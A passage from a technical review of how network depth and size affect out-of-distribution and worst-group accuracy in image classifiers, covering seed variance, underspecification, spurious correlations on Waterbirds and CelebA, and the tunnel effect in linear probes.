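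A rough calculation supports this explanation. If a network's errors on the 85,054 test patches were independent, its accuracy would vary between runs by only about √(0.70 × 0.30 / 85,054), or 0.16 points. It actually varies by 6.4 points, which is what one would expect from about 50 independent patches. A run that handles a stain badly probably gets thousands of similar patches wrong.

### Underspecification

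*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Suppose both cell shape and stain colour help to identify tumours at the three training hospitals. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on shape, and another might produce one that relies mostly on colour. The two models could do equally well on the ID validation data but perform differently on slides from a hospital with different stains.

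D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks' mean accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also found this kind of variation in a medical task, when they tested networks on retinal photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

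Seeds also matter on ID data, but much less. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and concluded that a difference of 0.5 points could come from the seed alone. Even these differences depend partly on which images are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that, on ordinary test data, repeated runs behave roughly as if each made its errors independently, so their accuracies would be nearly equal on a large enough test set. Under distribution shift, however, the runs differed in their true accuracy.

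Changing only a network's last layer can greatly change its OOD accuracy. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) took a DenseNet trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only its final classifier, using a method that searches for varied solutions. OOD accuracy varied more among these classifiers than among full networks trained with different seeds, and it had no correlation with ID accuracy. Ordinary retraining of the classifier gave almost the same accuracy every time, so changing the seed can miss these solutions.

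### ResNets of different depth

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares ResNets of three depths on Camelyon17 and two other WILDS tasks. The table lists their out-of-distribution performance in percent.

| Task and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, from scratch | 82.8 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Tissue slides, pretrained | 84.4 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
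| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | 51.8 | 53.4 | 43.4 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained | 59.5 | 66.8 | 69.7 |
| Satellite images, from scratch | 27.1 | 28.6 | 22.4 |
| Satellite images, pretrained | 41.1 | 49.8 | 48.6 |

With pretraining, ResNet-101 and ResNet-18 score about the same on tissue slides, though ResNet-101 does better by about 10 points on wildlife images and 8 on satellite images. Without pretraining, ResNet-101 is the worst of the three networks on every task. Extra layers may help under shift only with more varied training data than these tasks provide.

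ResNet-18's 7-point lead over ResNet-50 on tissue slides may be due to variation between runs, even though the margins of error for these figures are all below half a point. Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs of their DenseNet. If ResNets can vary that much, a few runs of each depth are not enough to establish even a 7-point difference.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

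Suppose that a shallow network averages 70% at the new hospital over many seeds and a deep one averages 72% (invented numbers), and that both vary between runs as much as Koh and colleagues' DenseNet. If we train each network once, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

√(6.4² + 6.4²) = 9.1 points

This standard deviation is more than four times the true gain of 2 points, so the deeper network would look worse in 41% of such comparisons. With ten runs of each network, the standard deviation falls to 2.9 points, and the deeper network would still look worse 24% of the time. Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds on this dataset and three on most of the others.

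A standard formula gives the number of runs needed at each depth:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For s = 6.4 and d = 2, n is 161. The next table compares this result with those for the two sets of photographs from D'Amour and colleagues' experiment.

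| Test data | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per depth for a 2-point gain | Runs per depth for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavily pixelated photographs | 2.4 | 23 | 4 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 6.4 | 161 | 26 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low, because researchers also have to estimate s from their runs. Still, enough runs to compare validation errors can be far too few to compare OOD errors.

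A larger test set doesn't solve the problem. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add variation between seeds to the usual standard error for comparing two medical-imaging models:

SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

Only the first term shrinks as the test set grows. The other two are each model's variance between runs. In their simulations, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, a single-run comparison needed a difference of more than 3 points to be convincing. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the last two terms alone would require a difference of about 15 points.

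More runs can't make up for having only one test hospital. The DenseNets averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, so a gain from depth at one hospital might not appear at another.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which choosing the network with the lower validation error leads to lower OOD accuracy. If OOD accuracy were only unpredictable, that choice would do no harm on average.

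They took ten DenseNet-121s that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds each. This produced 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for similarity:

penalty = Σ_images Σ_(i<j) ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

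Here h is the list of features from the frozen layers, and g_i is classifier i's score for the class it chooses. The gradient ∇g_i(h) measures how strongly each feature affects that score. The penalty is large when two classifiers depend on the same features in the same way, so training pushes them to depend on different features. This gave another 24,000 classifiers.

For nearly all of the ten networks, the ordinary classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small and came mainly from varying the number of training passes. The varied classifiers covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. OOD accuracy first rose and then fell as ID accuracy increased.

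Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney's team plotted only the classifiers from the tenth pass and pooled all ten networks, the decline disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues, who had reported no trade-off in a large study of pretrained networks, had found the same band.

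Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets, without the similarity penalty, and found some trade-off on four:

| Dataset | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers from other years | Clear trade-off |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | Clear trade-off |
| Toxic online comments | Trade-off with fine-tuning, very slight with frozen features |
| Yearbook portraits from other years | Mostly positive, slight trade-off among the best models |
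| Hospital readmissions from other years | Mostly positive |

A small example shows how a trade-off can arise. Suppose the target is y = x + ε, where x is a reliable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. Predicting y from x alone gives a mean squared error of 1 on any data. A second feature, z, equals y plus separate noise of variance α². If the prediction is x + w(z − x), the error is

(1 − w)² + w²α²

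If α² is 1 in the training data, the best weight is w = 1/2, which halves the ID error to 0.5. If α² is 9 at a new hospital, the same predictor has an error of 2.5, compared with 1 without z. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, adding such a feature lowers ID error but raises OOD error if the feature's noise changes enough.

Every network in their Camelyon17 experiment was a DenseNet-121, so depth did not vary. A deeper network might pick up more unstable features like z, more reliable ones like x, or both. Methods that build in knowledge about tissue images beat the experiment's best ID and OOD accuracies, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit for the task.

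### Wrong labels and nuisance features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* gives more specific conditions for a reversal. Its theorem concerns a linear classifier with weights ŵ, which predicts a class from the sign of the score ŵᵀx. A few features carry the signal. The others are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label, and the shift changes only these. If the classifier uses k nuisance features, the theorem requires that

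- the weight on each of them has a size between τ and M, with τ above zero
- the shift lowers the score on average, by at least γ times the total size of these weights
- the example's original score is positive but no higher than τγk

The average drop in the score is then at least τγk, which grows in proportion to k, while the random part of the shift grows only with √k. With enough nuisance features, the shift overturns almost every positive prediction. The probability of this is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

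Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

C is the highest score any example receives, and σ measures the shift's random variation. If every nuisance weight is 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the shift overturns at least 22% of the positive predictions when there are 50 nuisance features and at least 99% when there are 100.

Wrong labels make a classifier use nuisance features. The signal can't account for labels that are wrong at random, so a classifier that fits every training label must fit these using other features. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the number of wrong labels grew too. Both accuracies rose when the labels were correct. The inverse relationship between ID and OOD accuracy was strongest when the shift directly opposed the classifier's weights, and it faded as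 the two approached a right angle.

The satellite-image experiment that showed this reversal used more than 400 pretrained networks, including ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. Width, learning rate and the penalty on large weights also varied, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The label noise was also extreme, affecting each training label with a probability of 0.5.

Only one of the two explanations requires wrong labels. In the satellite experiment, a misleading link between region and label did not reverse the trend when the labels were correct. Teney and colleagues found the decline on Camelyon17 without adding wrong labels, and their theorem doesn't require them. But Camelyon17 may already contain some. A patch is labelled positive if even one pixel in its central region is marked as tumour, so small errors in a pathologist's outline can change the labels of patches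 at a tumour's edge.

### How common reversals are

Teney and colleagues found at least a slight trade-off on five of six datasets, but this probably overstates how common reversals are. They chose datasets that researchers use to study OOD failures, and such datasets tend to have severe shifts or misleading clues. On one of the five, the trade-off appeared only among the best models. They also say that it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur.

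Their criticism of earlier work also applies more to some datasets than to others. On re-collected, foggy and satellite images, Miller and colleagues' networks stayed close to the common trend throughout training. A reversal seems unlikely for shifts like these if training is ordinary and the labels are mostly correct. It is more plausible when a feature such as a hospital's staining strongly predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

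There is little direct evidence that extra layers cause a reversal. The closest case is on tissue slides, where ResNet-18 scored 82.8% and ResNet-101 scored 75.3%. This would count as a reversal only if ResNet-101 also had the higher ID accuracy.

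## Misleading backgrounds: depth and worst-group error

Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset around a known misleading clue, the background of a bird photograph. Deeper pretrained networks make far fewer mistakes on the rare photographs whose background misleads, and their error falls by more percentage points on these photographs than on average. Depth makes almost no difference to worst-group error on photographs of faces or in ResNets trained from scratch. When researchers give rare groups extra weight in training, larger models can do worse on those groups than smaller ones.

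### Waterbirds and CelebA

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) studies such correlations using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell water birds from land birds. In 95% of the training images, water birds appear on an ocean or lake and land birds in a forest.

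The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The group sizes below are real, and the errors are invented.

| Group | Training photographs | Shallow network's error | Deep network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 3% | 1% |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 20% | 20% |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 50% | 50% |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 10% | 5% |
| Average, weighted by group size | – | 5.7% | 3.2% |
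| Worst group | – | 50% | 50% |

If ε_g is the error on group g and w_g is the group's share of the training data, then

average error = Σ w_g ε_g

worst-group error = max_g ε_g

Because the weights come from the training data, the average error stands in for validation error. In the example, the deeper network reduces the average error by almost half but is no better on water birds in a forest. A classifier that used only the background would have an average error of 5% but would misclassify every photograph in the two rare groups.

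CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has a similar problem. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading clue because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. The test set has only 180 blond men, so an error rate near 50% on this group has a margin of error of about 7 points, which would make small gains from depth hard to detect.

### Depth under ordinary training

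In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied depth under ordinary training, which minimises the average loss without using group labels. They trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, and VGG networks with batch normalisation and 11 or more layers, until the networks fitted nearly all the training images. They used Waterbirds, the CelebA blond-hair task and a second CelebA task, recognising lipstick, in which earrings are the misleading clue.

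| Networks | Worst-group error on Waterbirds as depth grows | On both CelebA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets pretrained on ImageNet | Falls | Almost no change |
| VGG networks pretrained on ImageNet | Falls | Almost no change |
| ResNets trained from scratch | Almost no change | Almost no change |

On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than ResNet-18's. Pham and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. They also report a worst-group error of 60.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If ResNet-18's error was close to that, a relative reduction of 18.39% would be about 11 percentage points.

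The average and worst-group errors at each depth appear only in graphs. But if a network does at least as well as the background-only classifier, its average error starts at 5% or less and cannot fall by more than 5 points. On either reading, the worst group therefore probably improved by more points than the average did. The average could still have improved more in relative terms, since a fall from 5% to 4% is a relative improvement of 20%.

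The improvement would hardly change validation error. Water birds on land make up 1.2% of the training photographs, so an 18-point fall in their error lowers the average by only 0.2 points. As with the unstable feature in the tissue example, relying on the clue can even lower the average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this for a regression model.

As with the corrupted photographs, the VGG results are the cleaner test of depth. Pham and colleagues also varied the width of pretrained ResNet-18s and of MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones. The wider networks had lower worst-group errors on Waterbirds, so the improvement isn't specific to depth.

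### Why pretraining matters

A network gets most of the features it needs for Waterbirds from pretraining on ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on the Waterbirds training set. They fitted only a new last layer, using photographs drawn equally from all four groups, and the worst-group error was 11.8%. Training the other layers on Waterbirds first lowered this only to 7.1%.

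A deeper pretrained network therefore probably does better because it learned better bird features from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. A network trained from scratch has to learn them from 4,795 photographs, of which only 240 show a bird on the wrong background.

On CelebA, worst-group error seems to come mainly from how the network uses its features. Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a worst-group error of 56.0% after ordinary training, which fell to 10.6% when they refitted its last layer on balanced groups. The network had features that identify blond hair in men, but its last layer gave too much weight to gender. Extra layers could therefore improve the features without reducing the worst-group error.

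The same team's comparison of 78 networks on CelebA fits this explanation. Among the best networks, average error did not predict worst-group error well. A ResNet-101 with an average error of 4.55% had the lowest worst-group error, 49%. A much larger ConvNeXt had a lower average error, 3.8%, but a higher worst-group error. After the team refitted the last layers, networks with lower average error also had lower worst-group error, and the relationship was nearly linear.

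*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traces the loss of accuracy to layers throughout the network. Shallow layers mostly encode the misleading clue, and deep layers mostly lose information about the object. Refitting the last layer works so well on CelebA that much of this information must still reach it.

### When larger models do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that increasing model size can raise worst-group error. They reweighted the training loss by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data. On Waterbirds, this made each water bird on land count about 62 times as much as each land bird on land.

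They did not vary depth. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to up to 10,000 random combinations of the features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18. The table shows worst-group errors.

| Data and training | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
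| CelebA, ordinary | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | About 44% | About 44% |

Average error fell as size increased in all four cases. The two rows for ordinary training show the same pattern as the invented table, but with real results.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the rise in worst-group error to memorisation. A small model can't fit every training image separately. If it relied on the background, it would get the heavily weighted exceptions wrong, so it has to learn about the birds. A large model can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions by fitting accidental details that identify each one. It then makes no training errors but fails on new exceptions.

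The extra weight no longer helps once a model fits every training image, because all the losses are then close to zero, and multiplying one of them by 62 leaves it close to zero. For linear classifiers that can separate the training data, reweighted and ordinary training lead to the same solution.

A large model could also rely on the bird and memorise the images where the bird's features are unclear. Which solution it finds depends on how much it has to memorise. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 images. If the bird's features pointed to the wrong class in 10% of images (an invented figure), a model that relied on them would have to memorise about 480, so relying on the background would require less memorisation.

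Sagawa and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier with one feature for the object, one for the misleading clue and many noise features for memorising. Among all solutions that fit the training data, training favours the one with the smallest weights w, and each memorised example adds to their size:

using the clue: ‖w‖² can be as small as γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²

using the object: ‖w‖² is at least γ₃ n / σ²

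Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number of exceptions, σ² is the strength of the noise features, and the γs are constants. The first quantity grows only with the number of exceptions, and the second grows with the size of the whole dataset. If exceptions are rare enough and the clue is reliable enough, the model relies on the clue. They prove that a large enough model then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a reweighted model without noise features can stay below 1/4.

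Suppose we discard Waterbirds photographs until each group has 56, leaving 224 in all. The background now misleads in half of them, so a model that relies on it must memorise 112 images, compared with about 22 for a model that relies on the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups this way, increasing model size reduced both average and worst-group error. On CelebA, worst-group error fell to 15.1%, although they used only 3.4% of the training data.

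Another remedy is to limit memorisation directly. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, and combined this with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and a language task. Where group labels are available, this approach can help more than the extra layers did in Pham and colleagues' experiments.

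### Why the two results differ

The main difference is the reweighting. Under ordinary training, small models already rely on the misleading clue, so increasing their size can do little further harm. Reweighting makes small models much better on the rare groups, but large models lose that advantage. Pham and colleagues also repeated the experiments on width and random features with ordinary training, and worst-group error did not rise. The results therefore can't conflict only because one team varied depth and the other varied width.

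The source of the features probably matters as well. Sagawa and colleagues' larger Waterbirds models recombined the features of the same ResNet-18, so they could memorise more but had no new information about birds. Each of Pham and colleagues' deeper networks had its own pretrained features. If better features cut the share of unclear birds from 10% to below 5%, a model that relied on the bird would have fewer than 240 images to memorise, which is fewer than if it relied on the background. Sagawa and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this, since larger models had lower worst-group error when the object's features were informative enough compared with the misleading clue. But neither team varied the depth of reweighted networks, so this remains a conjecture.

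Balancing the classes, which needs no group labels, can also change how network size affects worst-group error. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) repeated the pretrained ResNet experiments with and without class balancing. On Waterbirds, larger networks improved much more on the worst group when the classes were balanced. On CelebA, balancing helped at every size but did not change the effect of size. In the ConvNeXt-V2 family, larger models improved on both datasets with suitable balancing.

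How the classes are balanced also matters. Discarding land birds until the classes are equal cuts the land birds on water from 184 to about 56, which raises worst-group error. On CelebA, discarding portraits without blond hair keeps every blond man and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. Showing the smaller class more often instead works badly on CelebA when training is long, probably because the network overfits the few blond men.

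Even with ordinary training, worst-group error varies widely between teams. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a worst-group error of 31.1%, about half of Pham and colleagues' 60.5%. The choice of network may explain part of this difference, but the difference is larger than the reported gain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152.

### Two clues at once, and newer models

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested networks on a version of Waterbirds that adds a watermark as a second misleading clue. Worst-group error under ordinary training was 33.5%.

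Alavi also analyses a linear classifier trained on unlimited data. Suppose the object's features point to the right class in a share p of the training images, and clue j does so in a share ρ_j, independently within each class. When every clue misleads but the object's features are intact, the classifier is right only if

log(p / (1 − p)) > Σ log(ρ_j / (1 − ρ_j))

With one clue that is right 95% of the time, p has to exceed 95%, the same threshold as in the memorisation count. With two such clues, p has to exceed 99.7%. A deeper network might therefore learn much better features and still fail when both clues are wrong.

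Among models that learn from images paired with text, size also helps less when there are more misleading clues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models without further training. In 26 comparisons that changed only the size of the image network, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead. The UrbanCars results varied widely, and the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. The image networks were transformers rather than convolutional networks. They had not trained on the skewed datasets, so memorised exceptions can't explain the lower scores.

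Average and worst-group performance improve together with a method that removes the influence of the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies such a method to transformers of three sizes, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on the background that matches its type. The table compares the smallest and largest models under two kinds of pretraining on images and text.

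| Pretraining | Average error | Worst-group error | Point gains | Relative gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.6% → 3.2% | 9.4% → 6.0% | 3.4 and 3.4 | 51% and 36% |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.3% → 1.8% | 7.6% → 4.4% | 2.5 and 3.2 | 58% and 42% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by at least as many percentage points as average accuracy, but worst-group error falls by a smaller proportion. Deeper convolutional networks showed a similar pattern on corrupted photographs.

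## New classes and what extra layers do to features

In the experiments so far, the new images showed the same classes as the training images. Extra layers can make a network's features less useful when the images show entirely new classes, such as species of flower for a network trained on animals and vehicles. In each of ten comparisons, the deeper network's final features were worse for telling new classes apart, although its ID accuracy was usually higher. Among the VGG networks, the harm was smallest when the training images were large and varied. It is unclear whether extra layers still do harm in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

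To test a network on new classes, researchers fit a linear probe to the features of one frozen layer, using labelled images of those classes. For an image with features h, the probe gives each new class k the score

w_k · h + b_k

and predicts the class with the highest score. OOD accuracy here means the probe's accuracy on held-out images of the new classes.

Under an ordinary shift, a network can fail because its classifier uses good features badly. A linear probe is trained on labelled images from the new source, so its errors are less likely to have this cause. If the probe's accuracy is low, a linear rule probably can't separate the new classes well using those features.

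### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, attached a linear probe to every layer of trained networks. They first tested how many layers a network needs before the probe can separate the training classes. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7, and the remaining layers added little. The paper calls the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

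| Network | Training data | Layer where probes reach 95% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

They then kept the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. Accuracy on these new classes rose through the extractor and fell in the tunnel. In most experiments, probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel.

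In fully connected networks, adding depth lengthened only the tunnel, which began at the fourth layer however many layers followed. The extractor also stayed the same length in VGG-16 and VGG-19, at seven layers. In ResNets, extra depth lengthened both parts. The tunnel began at layer 13 in ResNet-18 and layer 20 in ResNet-34, so about seven of the 16 extra layers went to the extractor and nine to the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues suspect that shortcut connections affect how tunnels form, but leave the question open.

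A trained network needs its tunnel layers, even though they add little accuracy. When Masarczyk's team reset these layers' weights to their values from before training, the network's accuracy fell sharply. But a network can do without most of these layers if it trains without them from the start. Shorter versions of VGG-19, trained on five CIFAR-10 classes at a time, did about as well as the full network until they had fewer layers than that network's extractor.

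### How compression discards information

Features vary noticeably in fewer directions after passing through the tunnel layers. To count these directions, Masarczyk and colleagues computed the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, which measure the variation along perpendicular directions. They then counted the values that exceed a thousandth of the largest. This count is called the numerical rank.

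In VGG-19, the rank fell through the tunnel to roughly ten, the number of CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the same class moved closer together, and the centres of different classes moved apart. Probe accuracy on new classes fell along with the rank.

This compression suits the training classes. Li and Xu cite earlier work in which convolutional networks with lower-dimensional features in their late layers generalised better. A network that only has to recognise dogs can ignore the length of their ears. But a probe that has to tell breeds apart needs the differences the network has learned to ignore.

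In an extreme case, a network trained on ten classes would compress its features so far that every image, including images of new classes, mapped to one of ten points. A probe gives the same answer to all images at the same point, so it could predict at most ten classes. On 100 equally common new classes, its accuracy could not exceed 10%.

Real networks do not compress this far, and a lower rank need not destroy information. A linear probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the features hardly vary. However, many layers set all negative values to zero, which can erase a difference. A probe also needs more examples to learn from a small difference than from a large one.

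### Comparing networks of different depth

Masarczyk and colleagues used small images and few classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, ran a much larger test with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They tested each network on eight other datasets, including flowers, aircraft, birds and pets.

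They measured how much of its best OOD accuracy a network keeps until the end:

r = 100 × a_p / a_m

Here a_m is the probe accuracy at the network's best layer, and a_p is the accuracy at the last layer before the output. A network with no tunnel has an r of 100%. In 48 paired tests of VGG networks, going from 11 to 17 layers lowered the average r from 89.2% to 69.4%.

Because r compares each network with its own best layer, this alone does not show that the deeper network ends up with worse features. In an invented example, a shallow network reaches 50% accuracy at its best layer and 45% at its last, while a deeper one reaches 70% and 49%. The deeper network keeps 70% of its best accuracy, compared with 90% for the shallow one, but its final features are still better.

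Harun and colleagues also report the accuracies themselves, which are enough to settle the question for networks trained on ImageNet-100. In the table, accuracy on new classes is the average over the eight datasets, using the last layer's features. Augmentation here means random crops and mirror images.

| Depth | Image size | Augmentation | ID accuracy | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
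| VGG, 11 to 17 layers | 32 pixels | No | 52.2% → 52.0% | 36.7% → 22.4% |
| VGG, 11 to 17 layers | 32 pixels | Yes | 63.7% → 65.8% | 44.1% → 36.0% |
| VGG, 11 to 17 layers | 224 pixels | No | 78.7% → 80.3% | 42.0% → 34.9% |
| VGG, 11 to 17 layers | 224 pixels | Yes | 83.0% → 86.3% | 53.9% → 51.9% |
| VGG with less pooling, 11 to 17 | 32 pixels | No | 63.1% → 65.8% | 40.9% → 32.8% |
| VGG with less pooling, 11 to 17 | 32 pixels | Yes | 70.3% → 74.4% | 50.2% → 46.7% |
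| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 32 pixels | No | 34.4% → 32.1% | 16.9% → 15.7% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 32 pixels | Yes | 49.7% → 50.8% | 34.9% → 33.6% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 224 pixels | No | 68.8% → 68.9% | 40.3% → 35.9% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 224 pixels | Yes | 81.7% → 83.1% | 53.4% → 51.1% |

The deeper network was less accurate on new classes in all ten pairs, although its ID accuracy was higher in eight. If depth made no difference, the chance that the deeper network would do worse in all ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

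These comparisons isolate the effect of depth fairly well. Harun and colleagues added layers and kept the rest of each design the same, so the probes received the same number of features at both depths. But the deeper networks had about twice as many parameters, and some trained for longer. With augmentation, for example, ResNet-34 trained for 100 passes through the data and ResNet-18 for 80.

### Where the loss occurs

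Dividing a network's final accuracy by its r gives the accuracy at its best layer. The table shows this accuracy for the VGG networks trained on large images with augmentation. NINCO is a varied collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

| New classes | Best layer, 11 to 17 layers | Last layer, 11 to 17 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.2% → 77.0% | 70.6% → 64.1% |
| Aircraft | 28.7% → 31.7% | 28.6% → 22.6% |
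| Birds | 34.6% → 35.4% | 33.1% → 28.7% |
| NINCO | 72.9% → 73.1% | 70.5% → 71.7% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 55.4% → 56.7% | 53.9% → 51.9% |

At its best layer, the deeper network is 1.3 points better on new classes on average, which is less than its in-distribution gain of 3.3 points. It loses this advantage in its later layers, mostly on tasks that require telling similar things apart, such as types of aircraft or species of flower. It stays ahead on NINCO, where the classes differ more from one another.

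With small images and no augmentation, average accuracy fell by 1.7 points between the two depths using features from the best layer, and by 14.3 points using features from the last layer. Even in this setting, then, most of the loss came from the late layers. Someone reusing a deep network for new classes can avoid much of it by taking features from an earlier layer.

### More varied training data weakens the effect

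Harun and colleagues found that the training data had a large influence on how much accuracy a network retained:

| Change | Average accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (10 to 100 classes) | 35.8% → 73.4% |
| 10 to 100 ImageNet classes, 10,000 photographs in all | 29.6% → 79.6% |
| 100 to 700 photographs per class, 100 classes | 79.6% → 77.2% |
| Images of 32 to 224 pixels | 68.6% → 78.4% |
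| Without to with augmentation | 64.3% → 78.4% |

The number of classes mattered far more than the number of photographs. This fits the compression account, because a network that must separate 100 classes has to keep more of the differences between images than one separating ten. Masarczyk and colleagues also found shorter tunnels in networks trained on more classes.

More varied data also reduced how much accuracy the VGG networks lost on new classes as they got deeper. Between 11 and 17 layers, they lost 14.3 points with small images and no augmentation, but only 2.0 points with large images and augmentation. The ResNets, however, lost about 1 point with small images and no augmentation, where their accuracy was already low, and about 2 points with large images and augmentation.

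Harun and colleagues tested eight networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes: two ResNet-50s, two ConvNeXts and four transformers. Only the ResNet-50s had a tunnel. On average, their last layers retained 82.0% and 86.2% of the accuracy of their best layers, while the ConvNeXts retained more than 95%. The loss was much larger for the ordinary ResNet-50 on aircraft, where it classified only 17% correctly from its last layer, compared with about 46% from its best. No two of these networks differ only in depth, so the results do not show whether more layers still hurt accuracy on new classes at this scale.

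The number of classes may also explain a disagreement about what the tunnel layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the extractor saved after the first task with the tunnel saved after the second, accuracy on the first five classes hardly changed, from 92.0% to 92.5%. Harun and colleagues did the same with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 74.4% to 54.3% on large images. So with 50 classes, the tunnel learned something specific to those classes. The networks also differed in design, so the number of classes may not fully explain the disagreement.

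Something similar occurs in large pretrained transformers, which are not convolutional. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that the best layer to probe moves earlier as the new data become less like the pretraining data.

### Feature geometry as a warning sign

If compression harms features for new classes, measuring it on ID data might reveal the problem before anyone has collected OOD data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested this idea. They treat the features of all images in one class as a cloud of points and measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Their measure, N_crit, is the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the clouds and still separate them at least half the time. It depends on three properties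 of the clouds:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

- P is the number of classes
- D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads
- R is the effective radius, or how far a cloud spreads relative to its distance from the centre
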